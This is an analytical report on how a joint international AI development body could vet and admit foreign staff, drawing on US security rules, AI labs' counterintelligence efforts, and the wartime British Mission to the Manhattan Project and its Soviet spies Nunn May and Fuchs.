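| Voting trust or proxy agreement | Foreigners own shares with votes | Cleared Americans cast the votes; the owners keep the financial benefit | Badly, since the other members would have no power left |
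| Limited eligibility | The company can't or won't accept any of the above, and one narrow contract needs it | Managers may be foreign if their government vouches for them | Only for less sensitive secrets, if a foreign government owns or controls the company |

The first arrangement seems the best fit for Forethought's plan because it has an American majority. It doesn't restrict which secrets the company can see, though each foreign director would still need permission to see any. But the other founders could together block major decisions, and officials might conclude that this gave them control of the company. Officials would then insist on the second arrangement, which requires a finding that access to the most sensitive secrets is consistent with American national security. For intelligence, nuclear and communications secrets, the agency in charge of each kind would also have to agree.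 The NSA is in charge of communications security.

A body in which the United States had no majority would also face a statutory barrier. Section 4874 of title 10 of the US Code bars the Defense and Energy Departments from giving a national security contract to an entity that a foreign government controls if the work requires access to the most sensitive categories of secrets. The secretary of the department involved can waive the ban after finding that a waiver is essential to national security. A president who had signed a handover agreement could presumably get the secretary to make that finding.

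The founders' lawyers could also argue that the statute doesn't apply because it refers to control by "a foreign government", and none of the eight allies would control the joint body alone. They could add that the statute restricts the award of contracts, and a joint body that paid for its own work might never need one. Neither argument addresses the separate question of whether officials could release the secrets to the body.

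The US government has been moving towards more scrutiny of foreign owners. Armstrong Teasdale's *DoD's FOCI Expansion Proposal* (2026) describes a May 2026 Pentagon proposal to require companies seeking contracts worth more than $5 million to disclose their owners and any foreign influence. Officials trying to close gaps in the rules might oppose an agreement that relied on waivers, so the joint body's founders would do better to ask Congress for a law that named the body.

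### Vetting people by what they can reach

A program that admitted only citizens would lose many leading AI researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share, because that figure includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. AI companies don't publish figures for their own staff.

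In newer data from MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which Khawam and Schnabel also cite, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The tracker also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. Being educated in China doesn't make someone a Chinese national, but any rule excluding Chinese nationals would clearly affect a large group.

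Khawam and Schnabel want companies to check people according to the harm that their access would let them do. Defence, aerospace and chip companies already manage foreign staff through technology control plans, written procedures that set out who may reach controlled technology and on what conditions. An AI company's plan would put its employees into roughly three groups:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government watch lists.
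- People who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, would also undergo a review of their foreign contacts. Investigators would look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.
- The few people who could move the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most thorough checks. The company would borrow standards from the government's clearance system, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and would keep checking after it had hired them.

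The company would also have to record employees' prompts and its models' outputs. In other industries, a log of who opened which file is usually enough, but an AI model can generate controlled information that was never in any file.

This is a sensible way to limit the number of difficult cases, and it matches how a joint body would probably work, with many people using the model and very few handling the weights. The founders could also insist that the two people required in the secure area under the SL5 draft come from different countries, so that a bribed or pressured employee would need an accomplice whom another government had vetted.

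The proposal applies to companies handling export-controlled but mostly unclassified information. It wouldn't replace clearances in a classified program. To use it there, the lead state would have to decide which parts of the work no longer needed to be secret and move them outside the classified system, so that fewer jobs required a clearance. Governments tend to be reluctant to declassify work, but it might be easier than clearing several hundred foreign nationals.

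#### The problem in California

Most of the leading American AI companies are headquartered in California. If an employer there pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character, state law requires the employer to tell the person what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report. An innocent applicant may want the report in order to correct a mistake, but a spy could use it to learn what the investigators knew. A specialist in economic espionage told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

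NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum on AI in national security, may offer a way around this. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting." The government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress could also override the state's requirements for a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

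Secret recommendations would create a new dispute in a joint body. American intelligence agencies could turn away a Korean or German researcher without telling the researcher's government why, and the other founders might suspect the United States of rejecting people who asked awkward questions. A panel of cleared officials from several members could review such rejections, but the agencies would sometimes refuse to show the panel their evidence, especially if it came from spying on a member.

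#### Chinese nationals

Graded vetting helps least with Chinese nationals. They have no licence exception like those for partner countries, so any job that involves controlled technology requires an individual licence. The arms export rules go further, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. A company can't always know in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the ordinary export rules or the arms rules. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from work designed to draw weapons-related information from a model, but not from all work with the models.

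That compromise is reasonable for an American company, but in a joint body that included China, it would exclude Chinese experts from some of the tests Beijing would most want to see. If the Chinese government worried that the model could design weapons, it would be unlikely to accept an American report saying otherwise. Either the United States would have to change its arms export rules for the joint body, or the members would have to find experts from other countries whom both sides trusted.

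Accepting a foreign government's assurances about its own citizens would be no easier. For Chinese researchers, American officials would have to trust the government whose spies they feared. If they investigated without Beijing's records, they might be able to conclude only that a researcher had no known suspicious ties.

### Suspected spies at AI companies

AI companies already worry about spies among their own staff. In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of planting a listening device in a company conference room. According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), the Justice Department alleges that the engineer was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. The allegations are little evidence of how often foreign governments succeed, but they suggest that a system designed mainly to find links to China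 could miss links to other countries.

Checks on employees also wouldn't cover everyone who gets close to a company's secrets. A foreign intelligence agent could form a personal relationship with an executive without applying for a job at the company.

The companies are spending more on people who look for spies. Ma cites hiring figures that Reuters compiled from the data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, and one security executive said there weren't enough experienced people to meet demand. The increase shows that the companies take the threat more seriously, but it isn't evidence that foreign employees are leaking more.

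OpenAI has walled off some areas of its offices with tents and turnstiles, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works, according to a Financial Times report described in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic says that people have applied for jobs under false identities and warns that foreign states could pressure employees after they join.

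A clearance can't prevent that kind of pressure, because it reflects only what investigators knew when they granted it. The joint body would have to keep monitoring its staff, but people with experience in that work are scarce, and many of them have worked for American intelligence. If it hired mainly from that group, former American intelligence officers would be monitoring researchers from the other member states, whose governments would probably want some of their own people on the security staff.

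## How the wartime atomic project admitted foreign scientists

In late 1943 the United States began admitting British scientists to the secret program that built the atomic bomb. Several of them were refugees from Germany and central Europe, and no American agency investigated them first. The two governments had taken three years to agree on admitting the scientists, who started arriving within months of the agreement.

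### Britain leads, then falls behind

Britain initially had better ideas about the atomic bomb than the United States. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms, not tons, of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. A government committee called MAUD took up their work, and that autumn a British mission described it to American scientists. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible.

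The Americans were slow to respond to the British MAUD reports. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *British Mission*, the chairman of the American uranium committee kept the reports locked away. Mark Oliphant, a member of the British committee, flew to the United States in August and told American physicists about them.

On October 11, 1941, Roosevelt proposed to Churchill that they coordinate the atomic work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to answer and made no commitment. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, counts this among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the United States, because Britain could still have joined as a near-equal. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, explains that the British thought they were ahead in the science and underestimated the cost of the factories. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had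 also warned him against letting the Americans do the work, saying that however much he trusted a neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

British scientists who visited America in early 1942 found that the American project was overtaking theirs. That summer Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned that its research was "a dwindling asset" and urged Churchill to merge the two programs. Churchill suggested to Roosevelt in June that they pool everything on equal terms. Lee writes that Roosevelt was no longer interested in an equal partnership, while the International Churchill Society (2013) holds that the two men agreed on unrestricted sharing but never wrote it down, so American officials could be ignorant of the policy or pretend to be.

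The US Army took over the American project that year under General Groves, and its security rules soon limited the exchange to two subjects, a method of enriching uranium and the use of heavy water in reactors. James Conant, one of the scientists supervising the project, wanted to restrict it further. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a letter of December 1942 in which Conant argued that the only reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the current war. He reasoned that telling Britain how to produce bomb material wouldn't help, because Britain wasn't producing any. Conant admitted that Canada might hold back heavy water, which would be a nuisance, or uranium ore, which would be more serious. He also saw that secrecy would be easier to control with fewer people.

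In February 1943 Churchill told Roosevelt's assistant Harry Hopkins that the US War Department wanted British results while refusing to share its own (Churchill 1943, in *Hopkins Papers*). The U.S. Department of State's *List of papers* includes further appeals from Churchill later that month and in March, and an enquiry from the British ambassador in April. Hopkins twice promised an answer. Meanwhile the British studied whether they could build a bomb alone and concluded that they couldn't finish one in time to affect the war in Europe.

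Talks in London in July 1943 cleared up some misunderstandings, and Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec on August 19. According to Lee, Roosevelt restored cooperation in return for Churchill's consent to an American commander for the Normandy landings. If so, Britain regained access to the project by making a concession unrelated to atomic energy. America's allies might likewise have to offer something outside AI, such as bases or trade, once the lead state no longer needed their help with the model.

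### What the Quebec Agreement promised

In the two-page *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, Britain and the United States agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it without each other's consent. Britain also let the American president decide its share of any postwar commercial benefits. This clause addressed Bush and Conant's suspicion that Britain wanted the technology mainly for use after the war.

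A Combined Policy Committee in Washington was to agree on the program of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada wasn't a party to the agreement, but Churchill had proposed a Canadian member because of Canada's part in the project, in a letter of August 11, 1943 (now held at the University of Cambridge). The agreement contains no voting rule, but the United States had half the seats and could hardly have been outvoted. The committee remained subject to the governments.

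The committee's members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange information about the whole project. Everyone else's access depended on their work:

- Scientists in the two countries would share research fully if they were "engaged in the same sections of the field".
- For the design, construction and running of large plants, the committee would approve special arrangements, case by case, wherever sharing would help finish the bomb sooner.

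This rule applied need-to-know to a whole country. When Britain gave up its own program to join the American one, it stopped working in most sections of the field and so lost its claim to information about them. Robert Norris, a biographer of Groves, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the wording about plants was just what Groves needed to withhold engineering knowledge. If an AI agreement had the same rule, a founding member that had never trained a large model would have no right to learn how to train one.

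The consent clause gave Britain a veto over use, the most modest form of international control, and the United States observed it. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) notes that Britain formally authorised the atomic bombings of Japan along with the United States. Some British officials tried during 1944 to open talks with Washington about how to use the bomb and who would control it after the war, but Churchill stopped them. The case shows that a lead state will ask for consent when it expects to get it, but not what Roosevelt or Truman would have done if Britain had refused. Britain had no physical means of enforcing a refusal.

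### Which work the British could see

Britain and the United States began by swapping reports. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, the American report put the cost of the project at more than $1 billion. Britain had spent about half a million pounds (roughly $2 million) in 1943. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British scientists, decided that they should drop the idea of building a bomb in England during the war and go to help the Americans.

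Fakley and Wellerstein describe a patchwork of access:

| Work | British access |
|---|---|
| Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion (forcing a gas through fine barriers) | A team joined, but all had left by autumn 1944 |
| Enriching uranium with magnets, at Berkeley | About 35 people, fully integrated into American teams |
| Bomb design, at Los Alamos | Open, in most groups |
| Plutonium chemistry and metallurgy, at Los Alamos | Closed |
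| Making plutonium in reactors, at Hanford | Almost entirely closed; Chadwick visited once |

Plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb, was the Americans' most closely guarded secret. But the barrier was only partly effective. Wellerstein notes that the British still learned a good deal about plutonium through their bomb work at Los Alamos. Britain's first atomic test, in 1952, used a plutonium device.

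Conant had foreseen the difficulty, writing that "the line between research and development is nebulous" and that the same people often did both. AI laboratories have the same problem, and it is probably worse. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous abilities sees how it reasons and where it fails, and can guess at some of the training that produced it. The lead state could therefore reveal part of its method to foreign staff even if it kept them away from the training code.

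### The British Mission at Los Alamos

Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, gives the laboratory's count of 19 mission members. Other counts differ because writers include different people. Fakley names 19 scientists and counts Niels Bohr and the physicist Geoffrey Taylor separately, as consultants. Piccolo also describes Chadwick, Bohr and Bohr's son Aage as members, though none of them is among Fakley's 19. Lee writes that the mission never had more than about 30 members, and that six members who led research groups made up almost a third of the long-term staff, which fits a total of 19.

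The Americans put these scientists into existing groups instead of a separate British section, and promoted them on merit. Frisch's group was the first to demonstrate how much uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction, and Lee credits one of Frisch's experiments with making a test of the uranium bomb unnecessary. Egon Bretscher led experiments on a fusion weapon. James Tuck suggested explosive lenses, shaped charges that direct a blast inwards to squeeze the bomb's core evenly. William Penney calculated the height at which the bombs should explode and was the only Briton on the committee that listed Japanese cities as targets.

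Participants disagreed about how much the British mission mattered. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, called the mission's help there "absolutely essential" and thought the final weapon would probably have been considerably less efficient without it. The official American history rated the British technical contribution "practically nil". Groves thanked the mission warmly in August 1945 but always added that the United States could have managed without it, and his 1963 memoir called Britain's part merely helpful. Bethe saw the scientists' work at first hand and Groves was judging the whole industrial effort, so both could be roughly right. Lee concludes that the United States would have built the bomb in any case, perhaps later.

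A program being handed over could likewise gain a lot from a few foreign experts in the right jobs. Fakley adds that the foreign scientists on the wartime project gave a closed community a source of second opinions. An AI program whose researchers have spent years agreeing with one another about safety might need second opinions more than extra programmers.

### Taking Britain's word

Groves didn't investigate the British scientists. He accepted the British supply mission in North America's assurance that British security had cleared all of them before they travelled. He doesn't seem to have involved the FBI either. *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*, a February 1950 press report, describes testimony by FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that the project's authorities hadn't notified him about the British mission at the time.

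Accepting British assurances about the scientists was quick and, in wartime, reasonable. British officials knew them and had employed most of them on secret work for years, while American investigators would have had to cross the Atlantic to interview the scientists' colleagues.

But Britain had known some of the mission's scientists for only a few years. By Piccolo's and Lee's accounts, seven of Fakley's 19 were refugees or immigrants: Peierls and Klaus Fuchs from Germany, Frisch from Austria, Joseph Rotblat from Poland, Boris Davison from Russia, and Bretscher and George Placzek. Piccolo counts 15 British nationals in the mission. If she means the same 19 people, at least three of the 15 must have been naturalised. Peierls, Frisch and Fuchs all were, and Britain rushed through Frisch's citizenship in 1943 so that he could join the mission.

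Britain's assurance about refugee scientists was less informative than it seemed. British security could check what a refugee had done in Birmingham, but during the war it couldn't ask the German police about his student days, and wouldn't have trusted their answer. Naturalisation made Fuchs a British citizen but added nothing to what Britain knew about him, and he was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union. A joint AI body would often face this problem, since many leading AI researchers have moved between countries, and a founding state would be vouching for citizens who grew up elsewhere.

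Groves made an exception for Rotblat, who had refused to take British or American nationality, but only after Chadwick intervened and Groves interviewed Rotblat personally. Groves therefore looked harder at a man who openly kept his Polish citizenship than at one who had become British, although citizenship is a poor guide to who will spy.

The Americans relied partly on monitoring and restricting foreign scientists after they arrived. The U.S. Department of Energy describes a network of Army security men in the towns around Los Alamos, and scientists needed permission from both Oppenheimer and the security office to visit other sites. These rules, which also applied to Americans, limited where scientists could go but did nothing about the knowledge they had.

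The practice continued after the war. In October 1947 a British office in Washington asked the new US Atomic Energy Commission to clear Fuchs for a visit, and the commission approved the visit by letter 16 days later.

### The harder case in Montreal

The United States had to trust one allied government at Los Alamos, but at Montreal it had to trust scientists who also had obligations to France, which was not a party to the Quebec Agreement.

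Britain and Canada set up the Montreal laboratory in late 1942 to work on reactors that use heavy water, a rare form of water that helps to sustain a chain reaction. Its first director, Hans von Halban, had worked in Paris with the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. When France fell in June 1940, Halban and a colleague, Lew Kowarski, escaped to England with nearly all the heavy water in the world. Several other French scientists joined the laboratory, alongside British and Canadian staff. (Alan Nunn May, who spied for the Soviet Union, and Bruno Pontecorvo, who later defected there, worked at Montreal too.)

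The French also had a legal claim. In 1939 the Paris group had filed patents on ways to get energy from uranium, and Halban later negotiated with the British over who would hold the rights in which countries. Anderson believed Britain owed France something in return. But at Quebec, Britain had promised not to share information with third parties without American consent, so it couldn't easily meet both obligations.

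The scientists had commitments outside the project. In July 1944 General de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French, visited Ottawa. Three of the French staff, Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt, arranged for Guéron to speak to him alone for a few minutes and tell him about the bomb. They didn't consider this disloyal, because they regarded de Gaulle as the head of their government. That November Halban travelled to newly liberated Paris, with British support, and met Joliot-Curie, who was a communist. Halban maintained that he had given away no secrets, but Groves didn't believe him. Halban lost his place in the project and couldn't leave North America for about a year.

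Groves's main defence was to tell the Montreal laboratory very little. In early 1943 American officials had already limited what it could learn, which left it short of data and heavy water. In April 1944 the Combined Policy Committee approved a heavy-water reactor in Canada, and the United States agreed to supply materials for it. The British physicist John Cockcroft replaced Halban as director. Even then, the Americans wouldn't explain how they extracted plutonium from irradiated uranium. They sent some of the uranium and let the Montreal chemists work out a method themselves. Groves also resisted letting the French staff go home. In its history of the project, the US Army's Office of the Chief of Military History lists their repatriation among the strains on the partnership.

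These measures delayed the Montreal laboratory considerably and did little to keep the bomb secret from France, since de Gaulle already knew it was coming. They may have protected the details, which mattered more. But Groves could treat Montreal this way only because the United States didn't need it. If a joint body's best team for some essential task included people on whom a government outside the agreement had a strong claim, withholding information from that team would hurt the whole project.

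A better background check wouldn't have solved the problem either, because everyone already knew that Halban and Guéron were French and what they had left behind. France isn't a founder in Forethought's plan, but a British or American AI company may well employ French researchers and owe foreign investors a share of its inventions. The founders would do better to list such claims before signing, and to decide which outside governments they will inform, than to discover a prior promise a year later.

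### How far the comparison goes

Officials and commentators now compare AI with the Manhattan Project so often that some scholars have started to object. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that analysts have examined the Manhattan Project framing, among other parts of the comparison, too little. Gibbons finds the analogy helpful for drawing attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. But a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, while an AI model may do harm later, when other people misuse a version that a company has released.

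Tooze (2026) complains in *Against historic normalization* that people tend to pick historical comparisons with comforting endings. The British Mission fits quite well, since its members did good work and the bomb was ready before the war ended. Anyone who uses it as a precedent should also have to explain the Montreal laboratory, where cooperation went less smoothly.

LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Putting domestic control first, however, makes a later handover harder. The American habits that frustrated the British in 1943 took hold while the Army was bringing the project under national control, and they persisted after Roosevelt signed the agreement with Britain. A government that classifies its AI program first and invites allies later should expect the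 same resistance from its officials.

The case is much stronger evidence about admitting people than about giving up control. Two governments with a common enemy and a long habit of cooperation put foreign scientists to work on their most secret program in under six months, with one relying on the other's word about security. The Five Eyes could probably do something similar with a few dozen AI researchers. But the United States never gave up control of the program. It kept the factories and the bombs, and Groves decided what most of the visitors could learn.

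## The atomic spies in the allied missions

At least two of the scientists who worked for Britain on the joint atomic project in North America, Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs, were Soviet spies. Bruno Pontecorvo, who worked on the project in Montreal, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but nobody has proved whether he spied before he left. American-born spies were also working at Los Alamos during the project.

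### Alan Nunn May at Montreal

Nunn May was a British-born physicist with fairly open left-wing views. He visited Leningrad in 1936 and belonged to a left-wing union of scientists. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, first noticed him in February 1938, when he attended a Communist Party meeting in a pub (Andrew Brown, *The Viennese Connection*, 2009). Being a communist was legal, and the wartime government knowingly employed radicals on secret work because it needed them. Nunn May joined the British atomic project in April 1942 and went to the Montreal laboratory in 1943.

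MI5 worried much more about Nunn May's colleague Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist. A 1938 police report named him as the leader of a group of Austrian communists in London, and Britain interned him twice. In 1943 MI5 saw a "definite risk" that he would pass on whatever he learned. His employers decided not to send him overseas but kept him on at Cambridge, where the project's scientists discussed all parts of their work freely. History News Network's *The spy who started the Cold War* identifies him as "Eric", whom Soviet intelligence regarded as its main source on the atomic project. Britain never caught him. The vetting kept Broda out of Canada but left him in the British program, and Nunn May, who had looked less dangerous, went to Canada.

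In 1944 Nunn May visited an American atomic laboratory in Chicago at least four times, staying for up to a month. General Groves questioned these visits in December. Chadwick interviewed Nunn May, and in January 1945 he told Groves that Nunn May was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed". At about that time, Moscow was ordering its military intelligence chief in Ottawa to contact Nunn May.

Nunn May gave the Soviets a survey of atomic research in North America and tiny samples of two kinds of uranium. The Independent's *Alan Nunn May* (2003) quotes a statement he dictated shortly before his death that year, in which he admitted to more. He had borrowed secret reports, many of them American, from the laboratory's library so that his contact could copy and return them. The theorists at Montreal had also written 80 secret reports, which Brown thinks would have been very useful to Soviet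 engineers.

In 1946 Nunn May said he had acted for "the safety of mankind". He later said that his first contact with Soviet intelligence was in Britain, after he read an American report warning that Germany might spread radioactive poison over a large area and thought the Russians needed to know. Brown dates this to 1942. Soviet intelligence then treated him as a source and later pressured him to continue. He took $200 from his contact, but it now seems that the contact tricked him into accepting the money and that Nunn May burned it.

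A defector, rather than vetting, exposed Nunn May. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with about 100 secret documents, some of which pointed to Nunn May. MI5 let Nunn May return to London, hoping to catch him at a meeting the Soviets had arranged outside the British Museum, but he didn't turn up. Kim Philby, who ran British intelligence's work against Soviet spies and was a Soviet agent himself, had read the file and warned Moscow.

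Nunn May confessed in February 1946, after interrogators told him that they knew about the museum. His confession was the only evidence prosecutors could use in court. A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. He had gone undetected for about three years after his first contact, but less than a year after the Soviets approached him in Canada.

#### Taking secrets home for an ally

Some scientists also collected information for their own governments. Nunn May told an MI5 interrogator that his superiors had sent him to Chicago with unofficial instructions to keep his eyes and ears open. He said they told him not to write a report because it could embarrass Britain. Brown considers his remarks in that interview unreliable, but Chadwick did write to a British scientist at Los Alamos, "We cannot leave all our information behind and go home with empty hands."

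When Kowarski, one of the French scientists, left Montreal at the end of 1945, Cockcroft told him not to take any written document, but added that a little notebook could hardly count as one. Kowarski carried his laboratory books to London in a diplomatic bag and delivered them to the French embassy.

A joint body might have more trouble with staff who take notes home for their own governments than with staff who spy for a rival, because those taking notes home may not think of it as disloyal. Member countries could reduce the temptation by agreeing at the start what their staff may take with them when they leave.

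### Klaus Fuchs

#### What British security knew

Fuchs became a communist as a student in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. A year later the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable about his politics. British officials gave the report little weight because it came from the Gestapo, according to *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003), a BBC News story based on MI5's files. The report was correct. A joint body would have a similar problem if Beijing accused a Chinese exile on its staff of being a security risk, because it couldn't safely believe or ignore the accusation.

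Britain interned Fuchs as a German in 1940, shipped him to Canada and let him return in January 1941. Peierls then wanted him for atomic research in Birmingham. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* includes Peierls's recollection that security officials at first told him he couldn't let Fuchs know what the work was about. Peierls replied that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what they were trying to do, and the officials eventually cleared Fuchs. He started in May 1941, and a Soviet document dates his recruitment as a spy to that August.

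MI5 asked the Birmingham police whether Fuchs was politically active. The chief constable had nothing against him, Peierls vouched for him, and Fuchs said his interest in politics was only "passive". Reynolds argues this was the wrong test. Someone who stays out of politics may be harmless or a spy avoiding attention.

Before Fuchs went to America, at least one MI5 officer, A. d'Arcy Hughes, wrote that a man like Fuchs "might well be expected to be passing information to undesirable quarters". His colleague Daphne Bosanquet thought it unlikely that Fuchs was in close touch with anyone of interest. She based this on a two-week check of his mail, and added that he had been in his job for some time without causing trouble. A Major Garrett thought Fuchs would be "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet communists, and MI5 cleared him.

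In 1944, when Fuchs was already in the United States, Garrett advised against telling the Americans about Fuchs's "proclivities". Groves had therefore accepted Britain's conclusion about Fuchs without knowing that British officers had disagreed about him.

The Americans were in a hurry too. An FBI summary of the case shows that on November 20, 1943, the head of US Army intelligence asked the State Department to speed up the scientists' visas because they had to leave England by November 22. That April, the FBI had agreed not to investigate anyone on the atomic project unless the Army asked. The Army gave the FBI Fuchs's name in March 1944, after the FBI asked who was in the British Mission, but never requested an investigation.

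#### How he came to Los Alamos

Fuchs first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the method of enriching uranium that the United States later adopted almost exclusively. He was one of three Britons with complete access to that research at Columbia University, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1951 report to Congress, *Soviet Atomic Espionage*. In 1944 he began giving papers to Harry Gold, an American chemist who carried them to Soviet officials.

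Fuchs nearly returned to England that summer. In *Letter From Chadwick to Peierls, about Klaus Fuchs*, dated July 14, Chadwick (1944) agreed with Fuchs that he would be more useful in England than at Los Alamos, where he would be one of many. But Chadwick could hardly refuse if the Americans asked for him, because keeping Fuchs for British work that had no significance for the war would cause resentment. So he asked Peierls to make sure, tactfully, that Bethe didn't ask for Fuchs at Los Alamos. If Groves raised the matter, Bethe was to say that Fuchs would not be especially useful there.

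London had already telegraphed that Los Alamos should take precedence over the project in England. On July 21 a colleague still expected Fuchs to go home, but Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos on August 14. Brian Cathcart, the historian who supplied the letter for publication, can't explain the change. He also wonders why a spy would have wanted to avoid Los Alamos. Fuchs may have thought that no exciting problems remained there, or feared that he couldn't get information out. Cathcart thinks Fuchs may have wanted to stop spying. Fuchs lost touch with Gold when he moved, and they didn't meet again until February 1945.

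The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs had access to everything about the weapons work at Los Alamos. He passed on extensive written information about it. Bethe later told the FBI that Fuchs knew as much restricted information as anyone and so had little need to question his colleagues. The need-to-know rule gives little protection against a spy whose job requires knowing almost everything.

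Fuchs's behaviour gave little away either, and a security officer listening for disloyal talk would have suspected nearly everyone else first. Another physicist, Martin Deutsch, told the FBI that many scientists at Los Alamos discussed whether to tell the Russians about the bomb, and that some thought they should do it without Washington's approval. Deutsch remembered almost everyone joining in, and Fuchs was the only scientist he knew who had stayed out of it.

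#### Cleared again in 1947

Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory. That year another MI5 officer, Michael Serpell, warned that Fuchs's quiet political behaviour didn't make him any less dangerous, and Harwell's security officer also raised concerns. MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947. It found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts, according to *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023).

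Fuchs visited the United States that November for a conference about which atomic secrets to declassify. The US Atomic Energy Commission cleared his visit without asking the FBI to investigate him, though the FBI thought the law now required the commission to request an investigation of anyone with access to Restricted Data. The commission's general manager later explained that it accepted British and Canadian clearances, "just as they accept ours".

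In March 1950, after Fuchs's arrest, the FBI suggested a stricter form of vetting by assurance. A foreign government that cleared someone would also submit a written report, and the person would fill in a questionnaire that American investigators could use. The founders of a joint body could adopt the same rule. The rule would have helped with Fuchs only if Britain had been willing to include the consul's tip and the disagreement inside MI5 in its report.

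#### The decrypted cables

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs. The United States had kept copies of encrypted Soviet cables during the war, and afterwards its codebreakers read parts of some of them in an effort known as Venona. A cable of June 15, 1944, reported that an agent called "Rest" had handed over a document and included part of the document's serial number.

In August 1949 the FBI asked the Atomic Energy Commission about a paper's number that appeared in the cables. The number belonged to a series written by the British Mission in New York, and K. Fuchs had written the matching paper. The cables also indicated that "Rest" had a sister in the United States, as Fuchs did.

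The FBI then found that it already had his name in its files. In June 1945, its London office had sent home a German police list of Soviet agents and communists that included his date and place of birth. His name was also in a notebook in the papers of the Canadian spy inquiry that followed Gouzenko's defection, and Time's *Worse Than Murder* reported that nobody had seen its significance for four years. Either entry could have led someone to look at him more closely before he returned in 1947, though neither proved that he was a spy.

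British officials needed Fuchs to confess because they didn't want to reveal the codebreaking in court. According to the National Archives catalogue, the investigation produced no evidence of espionage, and his conviction rested solely on his confession. He confessed to MI5 in January 1950, when his family connections with East Germany were already putting his job at risk. Police arrested him on February 2, and on March 1 a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He told the FBI that he had spied because he believed in communism, and that he had stopped in early 1949 after growing doubts about Soviet policy. About eight years passed between his recruitment and his identification.

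#### Who may question a spy?

The FBI wanted to ask Fuchs about his American contacts at once, but he was in a British prison. British officials replied that no foreign police force had ever questioned a British prisoner, that the FBI had to wait until the trial and the appeal period were over, and that a new interrogator might destroy the trust MI5's interrogator had built with Fuchs. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover was "outraged". In May Britain agreed to an interview, provided that the questions did not deal with atomic intelligence as such and that the Americans kept the interview secret. Britain relaxed both conditions after the FBI objected.

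FBI agents first met Fuchs on May 20, 15 weeks after his arrest. He identified photographs of Gold, whom the FBI had by then found mainly through its own investigation. In a joint body, one government could easily be holding a spy who stole another's secrets. The founders should agree beforehand that investigators from every affected member may question a suspect, and how soon they may do so.

Fuchs's arrest also interrupted atomic talks between the United States, Britain and Canada, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), by the British Foreign Office's historians. Other scientists came under suspicion, and MI5 tapped Peierls's telephone and opened his mail. Senator John Bricker said the case confirmed his opposition to using foreign scientists on atomic projects. Kassimeris and Price argue that the suspicion damaged the careers of several people who had worked with Fuchs. A joint body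 that overreacted to its first spy could lose many other people as well.

### Bruno Pontecorvo

Pontecorvo was an Italian physicist who had worked in Paris and escaped to the United States when Germany invaded France. He joined the Montreal laboratory in early 1943. During the war the FBI found communist literature at his home in Oklahoma and reported it to British officials in Washington, but this didn't keep him out of the project. He helped design the Canadian heavy-water reactor, held secret discussions in Chicago and knew something about the American plutonium plants. He became a British citizen in 1948 and moved to Harwell.

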